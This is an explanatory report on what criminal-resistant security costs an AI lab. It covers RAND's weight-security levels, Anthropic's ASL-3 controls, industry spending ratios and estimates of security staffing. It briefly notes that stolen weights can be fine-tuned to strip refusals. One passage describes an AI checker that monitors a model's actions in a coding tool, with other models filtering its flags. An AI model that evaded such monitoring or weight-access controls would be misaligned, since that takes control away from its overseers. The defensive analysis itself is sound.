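# What baseline security costs a fast-growing AI lab in money, staff and research time

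## What protection against criminals means and what a lab has to pay for

An AI lab is a company that develops large AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model works well. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the lab. Labs that sell access to their models therefore protect the weights, which takes money, staff and working time.

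The cost of baseline security depends mostly on which attackers the lab means to stop. Defending against an intelligence service that has singled out the lab costs far more than defending against a gang looking for a ransom. A *criminal-resistant baseline* means security good enough to stop organized cybercrime groups and ordinary insiders, but not a state's targeted operation.

### Why a criminal group might want the weights

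Weights cost far more to produce than to use. A study of how to protect them by the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). These figures are old by the field's standards, but the gap between them explains why criminals would want to steal weights. A thief also needs hardware, some skill in machine learning and knowledge of the model's architecture, but these cost little compared with a training run.

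A stolen copy also runs without safeguards. A lab can monitor what its customers ask and train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the lab can't monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's servers, and that a little further training removes the refusals. This worry is behind Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the security the company built around its Claude Opus 4 model. The company is mainly worried that a person with basic scientific training could get long, unsupervised help with a biological or chemical weapon.

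Most criminals want money, and they can get it from stolen files by selling them or threatening to publish them. Both already happen to AI companies. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that in May 2026 a group named TeamPCP offered 450 code repositories from the French lab Mistral for about $25,000 and promised to leak everything free if nobody bought them. Thieves also auctioned data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. The newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Mercor paid the ransom. Groups that steal files don't have to run the extortion themselves. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked one that breaks into networks and then works with specialist ransomware and extortion services to make money from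 the access.

These thieves took code and data, so their cases are only indirect evidence about weight theft. RAND knew of one leak of a leading model's weights, arguably two, and in both cases someone who already had access put the file online. Thieves who want money are probably more likely to extort the lab than to resell the weights. A buyer needs costly hardware and cannot openly sell the result, while the lab has a strong reason to pay for silence. The Mistral price is also a hint that resale pays badly.

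### RAND's five levels and the attacker behind each

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each a list of measures that should probably stop a matching class of attacker. Its researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, from phishing to armed break-in, and consulted 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Experts scored how feasible each method was for each of the five classes of attacker. RAND then generally placed a defence against a method in the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use that method.

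Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report on protecting research ideas, reprint the attacker definitions unchanged:

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
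| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups, routine operations | 100, in several trades | A year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The criminal-resistant baseline sits at about the third row. The $1 million in that row is the budget for a single operation by a group that already owns its attack tools and servers but starts with no access to the lab. Insiders share the row, even though a disgruntled researcher has neither the money nor the skills of a syndicate. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that this is because both get past the first line of defence. The employee is already inside, and the syndicate may hold a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know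 about. The defences against the two overlap and cost roughly the same.

The numbers are rough thresholds that measure attackers by labour and dollars, so they become outdated as hacking requires less of either. Language models have made successful attacks much easier, according to *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*. If so, ten people with $1 million can now do more than RAND's experts had in mind in 2024, and a lab that built exactly to the SL3 list is less protected against such a group than the list intended.

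Experts largely agreed on the first two levels. At SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting a slightly stricter list and others a slightly looser one. Above SL3 they disagreed on fundamentals. RAND considers SL5 currently out of reach for any system connected to the internet.

### Who the ASL-3 Security Standard is meant to stop

Anthropic has published the most detailed company standard at this level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) sets out an ASL-3 Security Standard, under which the company must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level.) The policy lists who counts as an attacker, which makes a direct comparison possible:

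| Group | ASL-3 Security Standard | RAND's third level |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime | In scope | In scope |
| Terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams | In scope | In scope |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | Out of scope | In scope |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | In scope | Not listed separately |
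| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new zero-day attacks | Out of scope | Partly in scope: SL3 assumes occasional zero-days |
| State programmes that target the lab | Out of scope | Out of scope (SL4 and SL5) |

Anthropic's standard and RAND's third level match closely on outside criminals but differ on insiders. Anthropic promises protection only against "basic" insiders, meaning staff who cannot reach the systems that process weights. RAND's example of a third-level insider is a senior member of the research team, who can reach those systems at many labs. Anthropic widened its exclusion of other insiders in May 2025, according to its change log, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced that version.

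When estimating costs, it is safer to use the narrower reading of "ordinary insiders". Full SL3 also requires measures such as an insider-threat programme that screens everyone with access to the weights every six months, and software interfaces that keep even authorized researchers from reading the weights directly. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings break the interface rule because they need full access to the weights. A lab that adopted all of SL3 would have to rebuild some of its research software.

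### What the controls do

Anthropic says its move to ASL-3 involved adding more than 100 controls to those it already ran under ASL-2, an earlier standard aimed at opportunistic attackers. It describes only some of the new ones. Each group of controls blocks one step in a theft of model weights or makes that step visible. In the example Nevo outlined for Rodriguez and Harris, an employee opens a message, code in it runs on the employee's laptop, and the attacker moves from the laptop to the company's servers, finds the weights, copies them and sends them out.

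Hardware-key login requires staff to use a small physical device as well as a password, so a criminal who tricks someone into typing a password on a fake page still lacks the device. Stolen logins are a common way in. Lawfare reports that FulcrumSec, an extortion group that claims 25 victims, typically enters through exposed credentials, unpatched applications or misconfigured storage. Hardware keys protect against stolen passwords, but the other two openings call for routine patching and configuration checks, which are cheaper.

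With **managed laptops and binary allowlisting**, the company configures and monitors every work computer and lets it run only programs on an approved list. Malware that arrives by email is not on the list, so it does not run. Anthropic combines the list with software that watches each device for suspicious behaviour, and it claims success only against "less sophisticated malware". An attacker who takes over an approved program, such as the browser, can still get through. RAND does not ask for strict allowlisting until SL4, and it warns that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they pull in so much outside code. Researchers use such software every day, so allowlisting is especially awkward for an AI lab.

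**Least-privilege access** gives each person and program only the permissions the job requires, which limits what a thief can reach with a stolen account. Under RAND's third level, at most 100 people may run their own code against the weights through an output-limited connection, 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 may make copies. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an example of why the head count matters. If a lab is 98% sure that each person who can read the weights won't leak them, and the risks are independent, the chance that none of 50 people leaks them is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. With ten people it is about 82%.

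**Two-party control** means that nobody can reach the weights without a second person's approval. In Anthropic's system, the employee authenticates with a physical key and gives a reason, a second person approves at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. A single hijacked account or dishonest employee is then not enough to reach the weights, so the control also gives some protection against the insiders whom the standard leaves out of scope.

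**Egress limits.** An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights file is so large. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to leave over an ordinary gigabit connection. RAND gives the example of a server that returns no more than 400 kilobytes an hour to researchers, and at that rate the same file would take about 285 years. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief needs only a tenth of the data or less, since compressed or partial copies may still work well. Copying a tenth would still take about 29 years. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether a lab could impose such limits without severe harm to normal work. Anthropic calls this its most unusual and experimental control, and in May 2025 it had only a preliminary version. Its limits were not yet low enough to make theft very difficult, but to set them the company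 had to map where its data flowed.

**Reviewed and signed code.** Attackers can also slip malicious changes into the software that handles the weights. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, a cryptographic signature on each change and a named team responsible for each critical part. Similar checks on outside software packages guard against tampering through a supplier. RAND adds that two-person approval gives little protection if an engineer can force a change through or edit the files another way.

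**Central logging.** The lab collects records from laptops, servers and cloud accounts in one place, where software looks for odd patterns and raises alerts. Logging shortens the time an intruder has, though it does not stop anyone by itself. It is more useful alongside the egress limit and two-party control, which make large transfers and requests for access to the weights rare enough for someone to check each one. Anthropic also uses honeypots, decoys that trigger an alarm when anyone accesses them. RAND lists them too, but notes that many experts think they do not work.

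Outside testers look for gaps that the security team missed. They include hired attackers, auditors and members of the public who earn rewards for reporting flaws. RAND expects an outside review at SL2. At SL3 it calls for a well-funded elite team with access to the lab's code and a set of employee credentials, so that the test also covers attacks by insiders.

Each of these controls also produces exceptions, which are recorded permissions to bypass the control for a particular person, system or period. For example, a researcher may need a program that is not on the list, or a training job may have to move more data than the cap allows. When Anthropic announced that it met the standard, it listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among its remaining tasks. A lab can therefore have every control formally in place and still have gaps, and closing them takes staff time for as long as the lab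 keeps changing.

### What any software company would buy anyway

Much of this list has little to do with AI. RAND keeps the two apart in its own tables, with one heading for the security of weights and others for networks, devices, staff and testing. Sorted that way, the controls look like this:

| Control | Where RAND's levels first ask for it | Ordinary or specific to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-key login | SL2, for sensitive systems | Ordinary |
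| Managed laptops | SL2 | Ordinary |
| Binary allowlisting | SL4, in strict form | Ordinary at security-conscious firms, rare elsewhere |
| Least-privilege access | SL1 | Ordinary; the caps on access to weights are specific |
| Two-party control over weights | SL3 | Specific |
| Egress limits | SL3 for some connections, SL4 for all | Specific |
| Reviewed and signed code | SL2; two-person approval at SL3 | Ordinary, with stricter rules near the weights |
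| Central logging | SL1 for access to weights, broader at SL2 | Ordinary |
| Outside testing | SL2; elite teams at SL3 | Ordinary, with a more expensive tier at SL3 |

The last column is a judgement, but Anthropic's account supports it. Anthropic says many of its key additions follow the practice of other security-conscious organizations, and it describes only the egress limit as unusual.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels match industry best practice and put a minimal burden on operations, while the third brings noticeable constraints. Even the third requires no more than security-conscious defence contractors and regulated industries already maintain. These levels are for protecting research ideas, which spread through conversations and documents and are harder to contain than a file. Each level includes the corresponding measures for weights and adds more,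 so if the second level is a light burden, the second level for weights must be lighter still. Their assessment of the third level probably overstates the strain for a lab that protects only its weights, since that level includes rules such as a ban on personal devices for AI research and formal walls between research teams.

### The three kinds of cost

Purchases are the easiest to see: device-management and monitoring software, storage for logs, hardware keys, guards, auditors and hired attackers.

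The useful measure of what security staff cost is the fully loaded cost, which is everything an employee costs in a year, including salary, stock, benefits and overhead. Companies often express the size of their security team as a security share of staff, the percentage of employees in security and security-adjacent roles. Anthropic reported a share of 5.2% in May 2025.

Friction is the working time and delay that controls impose on everyone outside the security team, and it doesn't appear on any invoice. When a researcher waits an hour for a colleague to approve access to the weights, the lab loses that hour and a few minutes of the colleague's time. Software for binary allowlisting is an ordinary purchase, but at a lab where people install new research tools every day, the time lost to blocked programs and exception requests may be worth many times its price. Labs can also spend money to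 reduce the time a control takes. Anthropic, for example, pays for computing so that its own model can help review routine code changes and save engineers' time.

All three add up to a total, and the total answers the question of what a lab spends on security. It does not answer what the decision to resist criminals costs, because a lab that made no such decision would still need laptops, logins, audits and a security team. The extra cost is the difference:

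*extra cost = (purchases + staff + friction at the baseline) − (purchases + staff + friction under ordinary corporate security)*

A device-management licence counts towards the total cost but not the extra cost, while an approval system for access to model weights counts in full towards both. Anthropic's two standards show roughly where the line falls. ASL-2 already required supplier reviews, security training, disk encryption, segmented networks, outside audits and rewards for reporting flaws, and ASL-3 added 100-odd controls.

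In practice, the cost of protecting weights is hard to separate from the cost of ordinary security, for two reasons. First, a young lab may never have finished this ordinary work. RAND's second level requires the basics everywhere, and a company that doubles in size each year can easily fall short of that. The lab's cost of reaching the baseline then includes years of overdue work that any software firm of its size would also need to do. Second, the new controls protect more than weights. Anthropic runs one security programme for its weights, other intellectual property, cloud systems and customers' data. A lab that attributes the whole upgrade to the weights will overstate the cost of protecting them.

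## What other companies spend on security, and why the ratios mislead for an AI lab

Much of the criminal-resistant baseline is ordinary corporate security, so an obvious way to estimate its cost is to look at what other companies spend. Surveys usually report this spending as a ratio, which lets a company compare itself with others of a different size. The usual ratios are:

*share of IT spending = security budget ÷ IT budget*

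*share of revenue = security budget ÷ revenue*

*spending per employee = security budget ÷ number of employees*

For example, suppose a company with 400 employees, $100 million in revenue and a $7 million IT budget spends $700,000 on security. That is 10% of its IT budget, 0.7% of its revenue, or $1,750 per employee.

Each ratio is based on an assumption about what makes security expensive. For the share of IT spending, it is that a company with more servers and software has more to protect. For the share of revenue, it is that a bigger business has more to lose and can afford more. For spending per employee, it is that costs rise with headcount, since each new employee needs a laptop and several logins and is one more person for a criminal to trick.

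Security chiefs quote these ratios to finance departments and boards when they ask for money, and some officials treat them as targets. In July 2026 the top civil servant at India's technology ministry said that at least 15% of the government's IT budget should go to cybersecurity, according to IANS's *Should allocate 15 pc of IT budget to cybersecurity* (2026). (That IANS is an Indian news agency. The IANS in the rest of this section is an American research firm.)

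### What ordinary companies spend

IANS, which advises security executives, and Artico Search, which recruits them, survey chief information security officers (CISOs) about their budgets every year. Their *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* draws on answers from 587 CISOs, collected between April and August 2025. Most worked in the United States. About a fifth came from technology companies and another fifth from finance. The respondents' employers had revenues from under $100 million to over $20 billion.

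On average, security took 10.9% of IT spending, down from 11.9% in 2024, the first fall in five years. Security budgets still grew by 4%, after growing by 8% the year before, but IT budgets grew faster because companies were buying AI and cloud computing. If the two years' respondents are comparable, IT spending must have grown by about 13.5% (1.04 × 11.9 ÷ 10.9 = 1.135). Security's share of revenue stayed at 0.69%.

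Staff and compensation made up 39% of the average security budget, software 29% and outsourcing 12%. The rest went to projects, hardware, training and discretionary spending. Although outsourcing's share is small, IANS (2025) found that two-thirds of security programmes hire outside firms to run part of their security operations.

The summary reports technology companies separately only for budget growth, which stayed above 5% in technology, finance and insurance. The 10.9% and 0.69% are therefore averages across hospitals, law firms, manufacturers and software companies.

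The 2026 edition came out in September. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* that budgets grew by 5% on average, while median growth was zero. Venture-backed companies, the group closest to a young AI lab, raised their budgets by 14% on average. Muncaster (2026) reports in *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* that only 71% of these companies spent more than the year before. Software rose to 35% of the average budget and staff fell to 37%. Half of software's gain came from a new category for AI security tools, so the two years are not quite comparable.

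A separate benchmark covers shops, restaurants and hotels. RH-ISAC, a group these companies use to share information about attacks, surveyed 201 CISOs in December 2025. RH-ISAC and IANS's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026) puts average security spending at 0.75% of revenue in 2025, up from 0.57% in 2024, while total IT spending rose from 3.2% to 3.9%.

| Average | IANS and Artico, 2024 | IANS and Artico, 2025 | RH-ISAC, 2024 | RH-ISAC, 2025 |
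|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security as a share of IT spending | 11.9% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Security as a share of revenue | 0.69% | 0.69% | 0.57% | 0.75% |
| IT as a share of revenue | not given | not given | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Staff as a share of the security budget | 37% | 39% | not given | 32% |

The two surveys roughly agree on security's share of revenue, but their figures for its share of IT spending differ by a factor of almost two. A lab would get a very different budget depending on which row of the table it used, even before accounting for how it differs from other companies.

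An average ratio is also likely to be too low for a small company and too high for a very large one. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports that budgets in the 2026 IANS survey ran from about $1 million a year at companies with revenue of $100 million or less to more than $30 million at those above $10 billion. Those amounts are 1% of revenue for a company at $100 million and 0.3% for one at $10 billion. Large companies can probably spend a smaller share because some costs barely grow with size. A company needs one security chief and one central logging system whether its revenue is $1 billion or $10 billion.

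### Revenue can multiply in a year

The share of revenue works tolerably well at ordinary companies because revenue and security needs both change slowly. At a leading AI lab, revenue does not. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports from the company's updated filing for a stock market listing. In the same quarter of 2025 the figure was $1.4 billion. At RH-ISAC's 0.75%, the security budget would be:

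*third quarter of 2025: 0.0075 × $1.4 billion = $10.5 million*

*third quarter of 2026: 0.0075 × $17 billion = $127.5 million*

The ratio is an unstable guide even within a year. According to Kitson's *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (2026), Anthropic's revenue that quarter exceeded the $16.3 billion it made in the first half of 2026. A lab that spent a fixed share of its revenue on security would have had to spend more in those three months than in the previous six.

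Few baseline controls cost twelve times as much when revenue grows twelvefold. A new subscriber adds revenue without adding a laptop to manage, and two-party control over the weights costs about the same however much revenue the model brings in. Some costs rise with sales, since the lab holds more customer data and criminals can demand a larger ransom, but these seem unlikely to account for a twelvefold increase.

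Growth this fast can also make a lab look negligent when it has only based its security budget on older revenue. If Anthropic had set its security budget for the third quarter of 2026 at 0.75% of revenue from the same quarter a year earlier, it would have budgeted $10.5 million. That would have been 0.06% of its actual revenue, a twelfth of the benchmark. A lab that has trained a valuable model but not yet sold anything has no revenue, so a budget based on the ratio would be zero, even though the model's weights may be well worth stealing.

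### Computing swells the IT budget

Security's share of IT spending is a misleading benchmark for an AI lab because a lab spends so much on computing, both to train models and to run them for customers. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of revenue, according to Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing. By comparison, the retailers and hotels in RH-ISAC's survey spent 3.9% of revenue on all their IT.

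If computing counts as IT, the 10.9% average implies a security budget of nearly $1.1 billion for that quarter. Caijing also reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term purchases of computing in the quarter. By the same ratio, those purchases alone would require an extra $545 million of security spending. Renting more chips for a few months gives the security team more machines to watch, but the lab can usually run them with the same software and login system as its other machines.

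Ordinary companies have begun to see a mild version of this. IANS's *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026), which draws on 355 CISOs at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, reports that security budgets grew but fell as a share of IT spending, because AI and other infrastructure took so much of the new money. You can't tell much from that falling share about whether security got worse.

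Applying the ratio only to office IT, such as laptops, email and business software, gives a more sensible number but leaves out the servers that hold the weights. The number also depends on where the lab draws the line between office IT and computing for models, which outsiders can't check. And a lab that rents its servers pays for the cloud company's guards and hardware maintenance as part of the rent, so some of its security spending never appears in a security budget.

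The table below applies the averages to Anthropic. Computing costs grew by 382% over the year, according to Caijing, which puts the earlier quarter at about $2.05 billion.

| Rule | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69% of revenue (IANS and Artico) | $9.7 million | $117 million | 12-fold |
| 0.75% of revenue (RH-ISAC) | $10.5 million | $127.5 million | 12-fold |
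| 5.8% of computing (RH-ISAC) | $119 million | $574 million | 5-fold |
| 10.9% of computing (IANS and Artico) | $223 million | $1,079 million | 5-fold |

For the latest quarter, the highest security budget implied by the ratios is about nine times the lowest. Jones also gives a dollar figure for companies with over $10 billion in revenue, a group that now includes Anthropic: more than $30 million a year, or $7.5 million a quarter. None of these figures is an estimate of what Anthropic spends or should spend, and they vary too widely to narrow the question down much.

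Spending per employee is steadier, because a lab cannot hire as fast as its sales can grow, and the cost of laptops, logins and training roughly follows headcount. But published figures are scarcer, and the summary from IANS and Artico Search has none. An average that included retailers would also be too low for a lab, because many shop workers have no company laptop and no access to anything a criminal wants, while a large part of a lab's staff writes code or works with models. The security share of staff, covered in the next section, is also steadier and has better data.

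### Weaknesses in the surveys

These benchmarks are rough even for ordinary companies. CISOs volunteer to take part. IANS and Artico Search start with the previous year's respondents, recruit more through other CISO audiences and give each participant a free copy of the research. A company without a CISO cannot be in the sample, so the averages probably overstate what a typical company spends.

Results also vary with who is asked and how. In the 2026 IANS survey, 45% of companies had raised their security budgets. *AI drives cyber budgets yet remains first on the chop list* (Tarre, 2026) describes a poll of 750 IT decision-makers, paid for by the security software company Exabeam, in which 95% planned to do so in 2026. Part of the gap arises because the Exabeam poll measured plans, while the IANS figure measured actual increases. CISOs tend to be hopeful about next year, and *AI tops cybersecurity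 spending as CISOs boost budgets* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 64% of those in the IANS survey expected an increase in 2027. But that can't explain all of the 50-point difference, and Exabeam has an interest in reporting that other companies are spending more on security.

Many of the answers in RH-ISAC's survey are guesses, and its averages are inconsistent. If security takes 0.75% of revenue and IT takes 3.9%, security should be about 19% of IT spending, but the survey's average is 5.8%. RH-ISAC and IANS attribute the mismatch to respondents estimating their answers and to the survey's method, which averages the midpoints of brackets and leaves out the open-ended top ones. They advise treating the figures as a rough guide.

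Averages over very different companies can also mislead. Suppose a software firm with $50 million in revenue spends 2% of it on security, and a retailer with $10 billion spends 0.2%. The average of the two ratios is 1.1%, but neither firm is close to it, and together they spend only 0.21% of their combined revenue. The RH-ISAC data has a similar problem. The average is 0.75% of revenue, but 53% of respondents chose the lowest bracket, from zero to 0.5%, so the average is too high for most of these companies.

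Companies also differ in what they include in their security budgets. One retail CISO told RH-ISAC and IANS about saving money by moving work to other departments, where it still gets done but no longer counts as security spending. A lab whose infrastructure engineers build its egress limits could report low security spending for the same reason.

The surveys' most serious weakness is that they record what companies spend, which may not be enough. Only 11% of the CISOs in the 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search said they had adequate staff, and 53% called their teams understaffed. CISOs have a reason to ask for more people, so their answers should be discounted somewhat. Still, a lab that matches the average is copying companies whose CISOs mostly think they fall short.

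Security budgets also depend more on how the company is doing than on the threats it faces. Hildreth (2025), in *IANS Research and Artico Search Release Security Budget Benchmark Report*, quotes IANS's research director, Nick Kakolowski, as saying that a security budget largely reflects the wider economy and the organization's goals. In RH-ISAC's survey, 37% of the CISOs who expected larger budgets gave company growth as a reason, and 7% gave an incident or breach. The 2026 IANS survey is some evidence against this, since 48% of CISOs with growing budgets cited increased business or operational risk, though that category could include risks unrelated to theft.

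How a security budget is split between staff, software and services is more useful to a lab than any of the ratios, because the split involves neither revenue nor computing for models. If staff take 39% of the budget, the whole budget is about 2.6 times the staff bill. At RH-ISAC's 32%, it is about 3.1 times. The multiple is probably lower for a lab, because leading labs pay engineers far more than a retailer does, while a monitoring software licence costs the same whatever its user earns.

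## How many security staff the baseline needs

The clearest published figure for security staffing comes from Anthropic. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company expected its ASL-3 Security Standard to take "roughly 5-10% of employees", counting both security and security-adjacent work. When Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it met the standard, its share was 5.2%. At a lab of 2,000 people, 5-10% would be 100 to 200 people, and 5.2% would be 104.

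The range was a forecast, while 5.2% is the share of security staff Anthropic actually had when it declared the standard met. A smaller team might have been enough. This one may also have been too small, since Anthropic still had exceptions to close and its egress limits were only preliminary.

### What the 5.2% may include

Anthropic gave the percentage without listing the jobs behind it, and "security-adjacent" could include many kinds of work. Anthropic's *Team Pillars*, an undated guide for applicants to the security department, lists teams for application security, infrastructure, developer tools, identity, detection, incident response and hardware, but also for compliance and "IT & Corporate". The guide is hosted outside the company's website, so it may not be official.

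A lab's security share of staff depends on which people it counts. An engineer who builds the approval system for model weights clearly counts as security staff. An IT worker who sets up laptops and spends part of the week on security is a borderline case, and so is an infrastructure engineer who maintains the egress limits. Suppose a 2,000-person lab has 70 full-time security staff and 60 people who spend half their time on security. The security share is 3.5% if the lab counts only the first group, 5% if it counts hours and 6.5% if it counts everyone in both groups. These figures exclude contract guards, outside monitoring firms and the cloud company's own security staff, because they are not the lab's employees.

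The simplest explanation for Anthropic's count landing near the bottom of its range is that 5% met the company's own expectation, so it had little reason to delay a new model until the share reached 7%. Hiring in other departments also lowers the share. A lab has to add five or six security staff for every 100 other hires to stay at 5.2%. Automation may also have reduced the need for security staff, since Anthropic uses its own model to review routine code changes. A count just above the threshold fits the first explanation best, but one count isn't enough to confirm it.

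The figure is more than a year and a half old, and Anthropic's later documents are less specific about staff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called its earlier lists of required controls "overly rigid". The appendix on protecting weights describes ten controls but gives no headcount. The roadmap, updated in October 2026, has security goals but no staffing figure.

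The roadmap includes plans that could move the share in either direction. Anthropic added goals for guarding data centres and securing the machines inside them because it is building more of its own, and this work requires staff. By January 2027 it also wants a central record of all its critical development work, with AI searching the record for intruders and misbehaving insiders, which could reduce the number of staff needed.

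### Ordinary companies employ far fewer

The budget surveys give a rough way to estimate the security share of staff at an ordinary company:

*security share of staff = security's share of revenue × staff's share of the security budget × revenue per employee ÷ cost of one security employee*

The 2025 survey by IANS and Artico Search supplies the first two numbers, 0.69% and 39%. Assume that the company earns $400,000 per employee and that a security employee costs $200,000 a year:

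*0.0069 × 0.39 × $400,000 ÷ $200,000 = 0.54%*

That is about one employee in 186, and Anthropic's share was almost ten times as high. Counting outsourced work would narrow the gap a little. If the 12% of the budget that goes to outside firms bought people's time at the same price as in-house staff, the lower share would rise to 0.70%.

Most of the gap may come from the lab's higher share of developers. If 5% of the ordinary company's employees and half of the lab's write software, the ordinary company has 10.8 security staff per 100 developers and the lab has 10.4. If 10% of the ordinary company's employees write software, its figure falls to 5.4, about half the lab's. Both figures for the ordinary company overstate how much security work goes into its code, because its security staff spend much of their time on payment systems and office computers. Still, a lab would need a high share of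 security staff even if it had nothing unusual to protect.

### Watching around the clock

Criminals often work at night and at weekends, so a lab has to decide whether someone should always be watching the alerts. A week has 168 hours, and one seat that is never empty therefore takes:

*168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people*

Leave, illness and training raise the number. If each person works 44 weeks a year, filling the seat takes 4.2 × 52 ÷ 44, or about five people. Even five provide little cover for long absences. *Team Pillars* lists 22 weeks of paid parental leave among Anthropic's benefits. If one person took it, the other four would cover only 160 of the week's 168 hours, even with nobody on holiday. One person also can't investigate an alert and watch for others at the same time, which is an argument for a second seat.

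| Size of lab | One seat (5 people) | Two seats (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.5% of staff | 5% of staff |
| 500 | 1% | 2% |
| 2,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

A 200-person lab with 5% of its staff in security would need half of that 10-person team to keep a single monitoring seat filled around the clock. It would do better to hire a monitoring firm, which shares each seat among many clients, or to have its own engineers take turns being on call. Both options cost less but are somewhat less effective. An outside analyst may not know whether a large transfer at 3 a.m. is a theft or a training job, and an on-call engineer will respond only if the software raises the right alert.

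A lab's need for night security staff also depends on how fast its egress limit lets data leave. An intruder who starts copying at 6 p.m. on Friday has 63 hours until the staff return at 9 a.m. on Monday. Over an ordinary gigabit connection, the intruder could copy about 28 terabytes in that time. Under the limit of 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example, the total would be about 25 megabytes. A strict limit therefore removes much of the need for night staff, but a lab whose limits are still loose needs them.

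Software can also cut the number of alerts people have to read. Anthropic has an AI model check much of what its employees do with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to catch harmful actions by the model. As of February 2026, the checker raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarized them, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Having people review every flag for five minutes would take about 833 hours a week, or about 21 full-time staff. Anthropic had tested the checker but not the filter, so it's unclear how many real problems the filter discards. Alerts about intruders may also be harder to sort than flags about a model's actions.

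### The team, job by job

The table below estimates the security team that a 2,000-person lab would need if it rents its servers. None of the numbers are reported figures. The low column assumes that the lab staffs one position around the clock and buys most of its tools. The high column assumes that it builds many of its tools itself, as Anthropic appears to do. *Team Pillars* describes Anthropic engineers who build the company's detection platform, its encryption libraries and a single system for managing everyone's permissions.

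| Job | Main work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and response | Watching alerts, investigating, maintaining logs | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Identity and access | Logins, permissions, approvals for the weights | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Laptops | Device management, allowlisting, exceptions | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Cloud and cluster security | Separating networks, egress limits, configuration | 8 | 15 | 22 |
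| Code security | Reviews, signed builds, fixing flaws | 8 | 14 | 20 |
| Supplier review | Checking outside software and services | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Insider risk | Investigating leaks and misuse by staff | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Compliance | Audits and certificates | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Testing | Simulated attacks | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Management and physical security | Planning, hiring, offices | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | | **56** | **95** | **139** |
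| **Share of 2,000 staff** | | **2.8%** | **4.8%** | **7.0%** |

The middle total is close to Anthropic's 5.2%, but this only weakly confirms the estimates, because that figure was already known and could easily have influenced them. The table is more useful for showing how staff are divided among jobs. More than half of the middle team works on detection, cloud security and code security, while few people do the jobs closest to the popular idea of catching spies and thieves.

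**Detection and response** is the largest group because it has seats that must be staffed around the clock. In the middle column, two such seats take ten of the group's 22 people. Another five investigate incidents, and seven maintain log collection and write the rules that raise alerts.

The size of the laptop team depends mostly on how many exceptions people want. Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 included a strict approval process for any software installed on a work computer. If a quarter of the people at a 2,000-person lab each ask for one program a week, and each request takes ten minutes to check, checking them takes 83 hours a week, or about two full-time jobs. The other five people in the middle column manage and patch the devices.

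Anthropic also planned for its security team to review infrastructure changes. At 200 changes a week and 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 67 hours a week, or the work of almost two of the 15 people in cloud and cluster security. The others would separate networks, look for misconfigured storage and work on egress limits, which need continuing attention because each new training system can move data in a new way.

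Identity work has grown because it now covers accounts for software as well as for people. *Team Pillars* describes AI agents that work alone for hours on research tasks and need their own permissions. A lab that runs many agents could have far more accounts than employees, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many identity staff it needs.

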